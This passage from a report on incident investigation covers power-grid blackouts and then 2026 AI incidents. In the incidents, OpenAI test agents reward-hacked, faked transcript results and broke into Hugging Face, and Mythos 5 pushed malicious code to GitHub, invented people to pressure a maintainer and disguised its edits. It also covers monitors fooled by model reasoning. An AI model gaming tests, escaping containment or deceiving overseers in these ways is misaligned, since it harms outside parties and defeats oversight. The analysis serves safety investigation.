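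Early conclusions can also prejudice legal proceedings. A court or regulator may treat a provisional cause as settled, and a company that has publicly accepted one may find it hard to defend itself. US law bars people suing for damages from using the NTSB's final reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) quotes the preamble to the European panel's factual report, which makes a similar separation by disclaimer. The panel says it does not intend to allocate liability and that its work does not limit any enforcement.

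Such statements may not reassure a company's lawyers. Ofgem opened an enforcement case against National Grid on the day NESO's final report came out. *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc* describes the case, which will examine whether the company broke its legal duties over the equipment at North Hyde. National Grid had given NESO many of the records behind the report. Ofgem could hardly have ignored what those records showed, but another company may now be slower to hand over its maintenance history after a fire.

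This is a reason to keep investigation and enforcement separate, but a weak reason to delay publication. If publication had to wait until every court case and penalty was settled, the lessons could take years to reach anyone. NESO published its finding on the cause without waiting for Ofgem to decide whether anyone had broken the law.

### The case against waiting

The clearest drawback of waiting is that other operators remain exposed. For ten months after the Iberian blackout, grid companies elsewhere in Europe had no root-cause analysis from the panel to compare with their own systems. The panel had described the cascade of disconnections by October, so some companies could have checked their generators' protection settings, but they would have been guessing which settings mattered.

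Lessons can also come late even when a report is on time. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe, and began by amending two recommendations from that investigation. The earlier recommendations were not specific enough about fast rises in voltage. This suggests that part of the lesson was already available before the blackout, though better recommendations might not have prevented it, because grid companies would have needed time to carry them out.

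Attention also fades, which matters most when recommendations are voluntary. The panel described its recommendations that way and had no mandate to monitor them. A grid company is more likely to pay for new equipment while ministers are still asking about the blackout than a year later.

Some delays don't improve the conclusions. The panel told the ESIG workshop that difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies had slowed its original timetable, and it recommended a permanent data-sharing system so that legal negotiations would not hold up the next investigation. Waiting for records that nobody kept doesn't improve the conclusions either. An investigator who wants to defer can usefully ask which evidence is still to come, and when. NESO could answer that in May, because Doble was still examining the transformer.

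An organisation under suspicion also has reasons to prefer deferral. "We are still investigating" is hard to criticise in the first month, and by the twelfth few people may still be asking. Fixed dates are therefore useful even when investigators miss them. Annex 13's anniversary statement, for example, requires them to say publicly that they have not finished.

### Interim recommendations

Investigators usually compromise by recommending some changes before the investigation ends. Under Annex 13, they must recommend prompt preventive action at any stage if they think safety requires it. The NTSB's interim recommendation on helicopter routes is an example.

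Whether deferring a conclusion makes sense depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose an investigator is 60% sure that damp bushings caused a fire, and 50 other transformers have the same type of bushing. If the investigator is right, each of those transformers has a 1% chance of catching fire in the next year, and each fire would cost £20 million. The expected loss from waiting a year is 0.6 × 50 × 0.01 × £20 million, or £6 million.

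Testing all 50 transformers for £50,000 each would cost £2.5 million, so it is worth doing now if the tests would prevent most of the fires. Replacing every bushing at £500,000 per transformer would cost £25 million, so that should wait until the investigator is surer or the tests have shown which bushings are damp. Interim recommendations therefore tend to involve checks, warnings and temporary limits on use, while redesigns usually come with the final report.

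Spain changed its grid rules several times before the panel had finished. Ara's *Competition now updates the anti-blackout rule* (2025) reports that the energy regulator, the CNMC, approved new rules for voltage control on 12 June 2025. In the autumn Red Eléctrica saw rapid voltage swings again and asked for urgent changes. CNMC (2025) approved some of them on 20 October, 17 days after the panel's factual report and five months before its findings on root causes. The regulator could act on the new swings without a full explanation of April's blackout.

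According to Strategic Energy, the October measures ran for 30 days at first and could last up to three months, and in practice Spain used less renewable energy while they were in force. On 20 January 2026, three months after approving them, CNMC (2026) again made temporary changes to three of the grid's operating procedures, this time with a review due within a year. The extension may have been sensible, since the panel had still not reported. But a temporary rule can become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it before the next blackout, and a review only helps if the regulator is willing to conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

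Investigators can also publish a provisional cause if they date it and keep earlier versions available. US reactor operators revise their event reports through supplements, and the public accounts of the Hugging Face incident came with dated updates. Readers can then see what changed and judge how far to trust the next version. This works less well for general lessons, because a plant that has retrained its staff or replaced its pumps can't easily undo that work if the investigators change their minds.

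## Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Two long accounts of the incident came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote the second with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The accounts match on most of what the agents did but differ on why they did it, and neither explains why OpenAI didn't stop them sooner.

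### Six weeks of changing accounts

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company blamed a system of AI agents but did not know which model was running them. It said it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

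On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. Its staff were investigating an alert about OpenAI's systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the match strongly supports the claim that the agents were OpenAI's.

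OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July.

| Date | Account | What it added or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | AI agents had broken in, but the model was unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | The agents ran on OpenAI models and were trying to cheat on a test |
| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The "pre-release model" in the first statement was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; agents had also used four accounts on other services |
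| 29 July | OpenAI's update | The outside reviewers were METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike |
| Before 26 August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used improvised message boards in training since May, and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | A detailed timeline, an explanation, earlier warning signs and planned corrective actions |
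| 26 August | METR and Redwood's report | How the agents reasoned and worked together, and a different account of their motive |

In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was accurate but could be misread as saying that the team caught the break-in. The August timeline dates the alert to 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The alert also concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in.

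Similarly, the 28 July update said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, using material left behind by earlier agents. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but was trained differently and not intended for release. The July statement was still true, but a reader might have concluded from it that the problem was confined to one prototype.

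Both final reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, within the 60 days a US reactor operator is allowed for submitting a written report.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames the incident on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks agents could not solve, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. Such behaviour is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

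The explanation is roughly that an agent receives a task it can't solve and, because it has a large budget, keeps looking for ways around the problem. Eventually it tries to misuse an internal service that supplies agents with software, where it finds traces of other agents and starts exchanging messages with them. From then on, each agent's discoveries are available to all of them. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

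OpenAI's most striking evidence is that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% (198 of 898) that no model had ever answered correctly. If each task counts once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), including at most about 15 of the other 700, or 2%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

These figures leave little doubt that agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board, but they don't show that being stuck drove those agents to it. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that fails keeps running and has more time to find the board, so the same pattern could appear if running time alone mattered.

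OpenAI's count of 198 never-solved tasks may also leave out many that agents had no legitimate way to solve. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 269 to 359, can't be solved using the software flaw the designers intended. If that is right, models must have produced correct answers to some of those tasks by other routes.

An unsolved task was also not enough to make an agent join in. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 agents would have had unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of it would have stayed away. The unsolved tasks therefore look like a contributing cause.

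Removing the unsolvable tasks from ExploitGym would probably not prevent a repeat. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, in a training task that depended on a file they couldn't reach. This supports OpenAI's general point about blocked tasks, but it also means the problem was wider than ExploitGym. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Its plan concentrates on containing agents, monitoring them, training them differently and responding faster, and lists no step to remove unsolvable tasks from tests.

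The evidence on persistence is a chart showing that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. OpenAI set the budgets, so this is somewhat closer to an experiment than the comparison of tasks is. But a larger budget gives an agent more chances to find the board by accident as well as more time to escalate its attempts to find a solution, and the chart can't separate these effects.

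METR provides the best figures on the influence of messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. One agent that recognised the attack as outside its task reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning is close to OpenAI's explanation. But most agents that had spent hours on the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figures don't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without encouragement.

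### The evidence from training

OpenAI used new methods to search the reasoning and actions of models in past training runs for the source of the behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for submitting the copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which its tools did not allow. It gained control of more of the computer than it was supposed to have, changed the timestamp and was also rewarded.

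OpenAI then measured how often such behaviour occurred. During part of one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those containing data the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

The faulty rewards come closest to a root cause in OpenAI's explanation. They explain why agents broke rules instead of giving up when a task was blocked, and OpenAI can correct them. But agents might also have broken more rules because they were becoming more capable in general. Training a second model without the faulty rewards would be a better test, and OpenAI does not report doing so.

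METR could not question the prototype or replay its decisions because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. METR's remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The claim closest to a root cause therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's analysis.

The word "rare" is harder to accept. The combination of blocked tasks, persistence and messages kept recurring inside OpenAI, though it rarely ended in a large-scale attack on another company. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents built a message board in May and were coordinating on a second server in June. OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, and agents had a new board two days later. METR found that they started two boards separately that day.

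### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated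 it.

Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. By the end of the first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To check whether the transcripts were enough, the investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found three. OpenAI ran a similar test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

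Using the new set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, a result this good would have had about a 4% chance of occurring. The larger set also changed the findings by revealing that agents had successfully faked some of the results recorded in their own transcripts.

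OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check would have missed anything absent from both. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They also couldn't read most of what they received, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

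METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have made the agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident of noticing if it had. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Claims about the goals of hundreds of agents depend much more on the model's judgement than quoted messages do, because a person can check a quote.

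### Answers or the scorer

The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said that the agents broke in "to obtain test solutions", and in August it still described them as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

METR's best argument is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out the expected answer to each task. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its answer in an unintended way. Details of the scorer might have helped them avoid that, but a stolen answer key would not have.

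The agents were mistaken. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR believes the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they had. If they had known this, many would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have ended up with excellent but meaningless test scores.

METR's numerical evidence is weaker. It had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so it attributed both motives to at least 86. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or attempts for about 30.

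If the model put 15 of those 60 agents in the scorer group when they belonged in the other group, the two motives would be equally common. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and says the motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want to read another agent's attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had treated that attempt.

The sample also consists of agents that joined after the attack had begun. The search for Hugging Face credentials had started two days earlier, when the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. That agent may have had different reasons from the hundreds that followed it.

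OpenAI bases its account on evidence that agents looked for test material on Hugging Face and copied some private test data. This evidence does not show why they wanted the data, and OpenAI does not publish how many agents had each motive. METR's explanation is better supported, mainly because the agents already had the answers. Many agents probably wanted anything that might help.

The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents wanted solutions, hiding the solutions better might prevent a repeat. If they wanted to understand the scorer, hiding the solutions would do little, because they had worked out the answers themselves. Adding the check they feared could make the scores more meaningful, but many of the agents had already tried to deceive such a check just because they believed it existed.

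The two accounts also appear to conflict about the records of the agents' actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which an agent had faked the result of an action. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different records from the ones METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR found no case of an agent rewriting an earlier entry. It describes the fakes it found as small, obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

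### How independent the investigation was

A sceptic could object that the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and influenced the wording. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. It also commented on several drafts, and in response METR corrected mistakes and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

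METR itself raises another objection. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

They reply that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions despite these pressures. They also say that, except where they note otherwise in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and it did give them far more data when they showed the first set was incomplete.

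The report offers some support for this reply. It contradicts OpenAI on motive and describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail for readers to judge them. But readers can't see which decisions the investigators would otherwise have made differently. As in utilities' accounts, omissions or softened wording are more likely than false statements.

METR was more independent than some earlier outside reviewers but had less power than others. Exponent was working for FirstEnergy on an insurance claim when it gave its new account of Davis-Besse, whereas METR took no fee and published findings that OpenAI might not have liked. But the NRC's inspectors at San Onofre worked for an agency that could keep the plant shut, while METR could return to OpenAI's offices only when invited.

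The two accounts are also not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its report, while METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Where the accounts agree about the agents' reasoning, they often rely on the same records.

### The warnings before the break-in

The largest gap in both accounts concerns the people at OpenAI. OpenAI's report contains a series of warnings:

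- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.
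- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time.

The repairs removed a shared password and blocked the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another weakness. Like changing the oil in the badly lubricated pump, the repairs left the underlying causes in place. The agents still had tasks they couldn't solve, large budgets and the habits they had learned in training. OpenAI itself approved the restart.

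OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how significant the agents' messages were. Yet its responders had found a message board on 27 June. Either this information did not reach those leaders or they did not grasp what it meant, and it is unclear from the report which happened.

OpenAI has deferred that question. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents, but gives no completion date. METR could not answer the question because OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation were outside the agreed scope.

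Publishing the technical findings first could help other companies protect their systems. FirstEnergy also explained the corroded steel at Davis-Besse before it explained its managers' failings. But OpenAI is not waiting for a laboratory result. The alerts and messages already exist, the on-call decisions have been made, and the staff involved will remember them less clearly over time.

OpenAI has announced corrective actions for its response process, including clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who may stop a test. It makes sense to introduce these quickly, but whether they address the cause depends on why staff let the run continue in June. The new rules should help if nobody knew who had the authority to stop it, but the same thing could happen again if staff understood their authority and misjudged the danger.

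OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, although OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued.

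## Finding the cause of an AI system's behaviour

An investigator can interview the OpenAI staff who let the test continue. Asking the agents why they broke into Hugging Face is less useful, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. The same problem arose in a second incident in July 2026, and investigators have since rerun parts of that incident to see what affected the outcome.

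The incident took place at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had set seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

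The agent ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with five other models had none.

### Four levels of cause

One possible cause is the agent's instructions and situation. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt (the written instructions that start a run) led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

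Another is the model's disposition, or how likely it is to act a certain way in a given situation. Most of the models AISI tested did nothing like this. An investigator can then examine the model's training to find what produced the disposition.

The investigator can also ask why the organisation's controls did not stop the agent. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring detected the activity only afterwards because AISI had not designed it for use during a test.

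Several of these causes can pass the counterfactual test. Without internet access the agent couldn't have reached GitHub, and a more cautious model would probably have left the project alone. The faulty prompt looks like only a contributing cause, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended.

The level matters because different organisations can correct different causes. Under the NRC's stop rule, a utility looks for causes within its own control. AISI controlled the test and Anthropic controlled the model's training, so both could follow that rule and name different root causes. AISI's planned changes are all to its own tests: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. These could prevent another attack from AISI's systems without making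 Mythos 5 less likely to attempt one elsewhere.

### The records each explanation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three types, adapting methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training. Contextual factors are specific to the task or its surroundings. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, deciding what to do or doing it. The term doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

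| Type | Examples | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, change logs, the standing instructions, logs from the connecting code |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty tool, malicious text on a web page | The user's instructions, outside information the agent received, details of each tool and its state |
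| Cognitive errors | Overlooking a warning, misreading it, choosing a bad plan | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions, with timestamps |

The model's reasoning and actions can help test all three types. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact version of the model, its settings, and permission to use the model.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent in the GitHub case wrongly assumed the project belonged to the simulated target, which is an error of understanding. The agent's decision to continue after the maintainer objected is harder to classify. If the agent still took the maintainer for part of the simulation, the same misunderstanding could explain that decision too. If it knew the maintainer was real, it made a separate and more worrying error in deciding what to do.

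The right correction can depend on why an AI system acted as it did. In 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had confused the email's instructions with the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking more clearly where each instruction came from might solve the first problem but not the second. An investigator would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to determine which had occurred.

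This framework has no separate category for decisions such as who may stop a test. An investigator would therefore learn little from the records in the table about why OpenAI's staff let their agents continue, or why AISI was slow to reconsider internet access. To find out, they would have to read emails and meeting notes or interview people.

Finding the cause also requires that the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. In 2025, Anthropic's default was to keep its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days. In August 2026, it discovered an incident from one of its own tests in January. If it had deleted its test records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone months earlier.

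### METR's framework for investigations

On 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is roughly a disposition, and a misalignment incident is one in which an AI system acts against what people intended. METR's framework has two groups of questions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it.

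The first group of questions is about the agents' behaviour. Investigators should find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators cannot answer that last question from records of the incident, so they would need to run new tests.

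The second group of questions is about causes and corrections. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably remove the cause. NRC inspectors ask a similar question about a utility's corrective actions.

To answer all this, METR wants outside investigators to be able to:

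- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or use the test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents.

A still more thorough investigation could use ablation, which means training a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

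METR's own work at OpenAI was narrow by this standard, because its investigators could neither run the prototype nor examine its training. They could answer many of the questions in the first group but almost none in the second.

Few incidents could be investigated in depth. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 documented 44 incidents at four companies, according to The Decoder. A single team spending eight weeks on each would need nearly seven years. METR therefore proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious ones in depth. METR (2026) already rates how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. These two ratings could help companies choose which incidents to investigate.

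### What a transcript can and can't show

Anthropic had to revise its account of three incidents because it had relied too heavily on what its models wrote. In the incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July, the models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation and appeared to believe it.

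On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added the January incident and withdrew that judgement. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Claude is Anthropic's family of models, which includes Mythos 5.

In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's system exposed credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

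Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that these systems were real by showing each tool result from the original run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions, described it as simulated for 72%, and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

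The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked only the copies a direct question. But excluding the actions for which the original model ignored the question raises the 1% only to about 1.5%. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something in the longer transcript led it to interpret them differently.

Questioning the model afterwards is of limited help. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when it was told the answer would be private. At least some of the answers therefore depended on who the model had been told would read them.

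Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, but at 44 of these the tools' output suggested that it was representing the environment as real. This output is sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats it as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

Investigators may not have the model's full reasoning. In the GitHub case, a smaller model summarised Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue because the plans involved deceiving people and breaking into accounts. Summaries made this way can therefore be incomplete where the behaviour is worst.

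Agents can also alter the evidence, as some of OpenAI's did by faking results in their transcripts. According to AISI, after someone publicly challenged the malicious code on GitHub, the agent edited its earlier activity there to look harmless. Investigators can guard against this by comparing the transcript with records the agent could not reach. METR argued in a post on 6 October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as they would any security-critical system.

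The number of transcripts is also a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

An AI that checks a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

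### Changing one thing and running it again

In a replay, investigators stop a transcript at a chosen action and let the model continue from there. The model's choices are partly random, so investigators do this many times and count how often it repeats the behaviour. They can then edit the transcript and see whether the count changes.

Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. Adding hints that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model said they were or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the hints, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

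When Anthropic added a blunter statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Anthropic also reminded the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next move, in 55% when it had taken one more turn in between, and in 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own continued activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow.

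Replays can also show that a model is less careful than a single transcript suggests. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

How bad that figure is depends on whether every further ten actions bring a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, which Anthropic doesn't know. If they do, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If instead the reasoning that kept it going also shaped its later decisions, the chance could stay close to 5.5%.

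One of its experiments suggests a simple change to how developers set up tests. The research model had begun to stray from its task when the machine it was supposed to attack shut down. Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, and it then always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When the replays started later, at the point where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

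Replays have their own limits. Another Claude model usually has to simulate real systems' responses, and edited evidence may look odd to the model under test. Any misbehaviour before the chosen point stays in the transcript and may encourage more. AI graders classify most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Replaying the GitHub attack

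Anthropic announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the GitHub case as well. It published the results on 23 October, the same day AISI published further findings. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays under similar conditions.

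One way to express the gap is the excess fraction, the share of Mythos 5's attacks that would disappear if it attacked only as often as another model. In 100 replays, Mythos 5 would attack about 83 times and a model with a 13% attack rate about 13 times, so the excess fraction is about 70/83, or 84%. Compared with a model that never attacked, it is 100%.

This shows that the choice of model mattered a great deal from that point on, but not which differences between the models were responsible. The models may differ in training data, rewards, abilities and how they use notes, and swapping one for another changes all of these at once. Mythos 5 had also written the transcript, so the other models had to continue a plan that was not their own, and they might have been less willing to follow it for that reason alone.

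The excess fraction also can't be read as a share of the blame, because the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Cutting off internet access would have prevented every attack on the real project, so internet access has an excess fraction of 100%. Adding the 84% for the choice of model makes 184%. Most of the attacks needed both internet access and a model inclined to attack, so they count towards both fractions.

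The 83% also applies only to the chosen starting point. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in only 21% of its full runs, because most runs never reached a similar point. The 21% is also uncertain because AISI's runs were not fully independent, as some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Neither Kumari nor Infobae gives the number of replays, so the precision of the 83% figure is unknown. If it came from 10 attacks in 12 replays, the 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to 95%; if it came from 83 in 100, the interval would be about 74% to 89%. There would probably be a gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in either case, but the excess fraction would be much less certain with 12 replays.

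Infobae describes a different comparison, which comes closer to isolating a cause because the model stayed the same and only its notes changed. Before the attack began, researchers edited Mythos 5's own notes to add a warning that its actions could harm real people, and the attack rate fell from 83% to 13%. The excess fraction is again 84%. Both press accounts give the figure of 13%, but for different comparisons, so one outlet may have made a mistake, though both could be right.

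Warnings had much less effect once the attack was under way. At that point, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. Anthropic again blamed momentum. The model's notes on its progress made the plan look already validated.

AISI's results are harder to reconcile with the edited notes. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI told the model clearly that its target was a real person outside the test, and the attack rate did not fall. AISI may have given this information later in the run, or the model may give more weight to its own notes than to outside information. A warning at the start of each test could help a lot if timing explains the difference, but it might not if the model discounts outside information.

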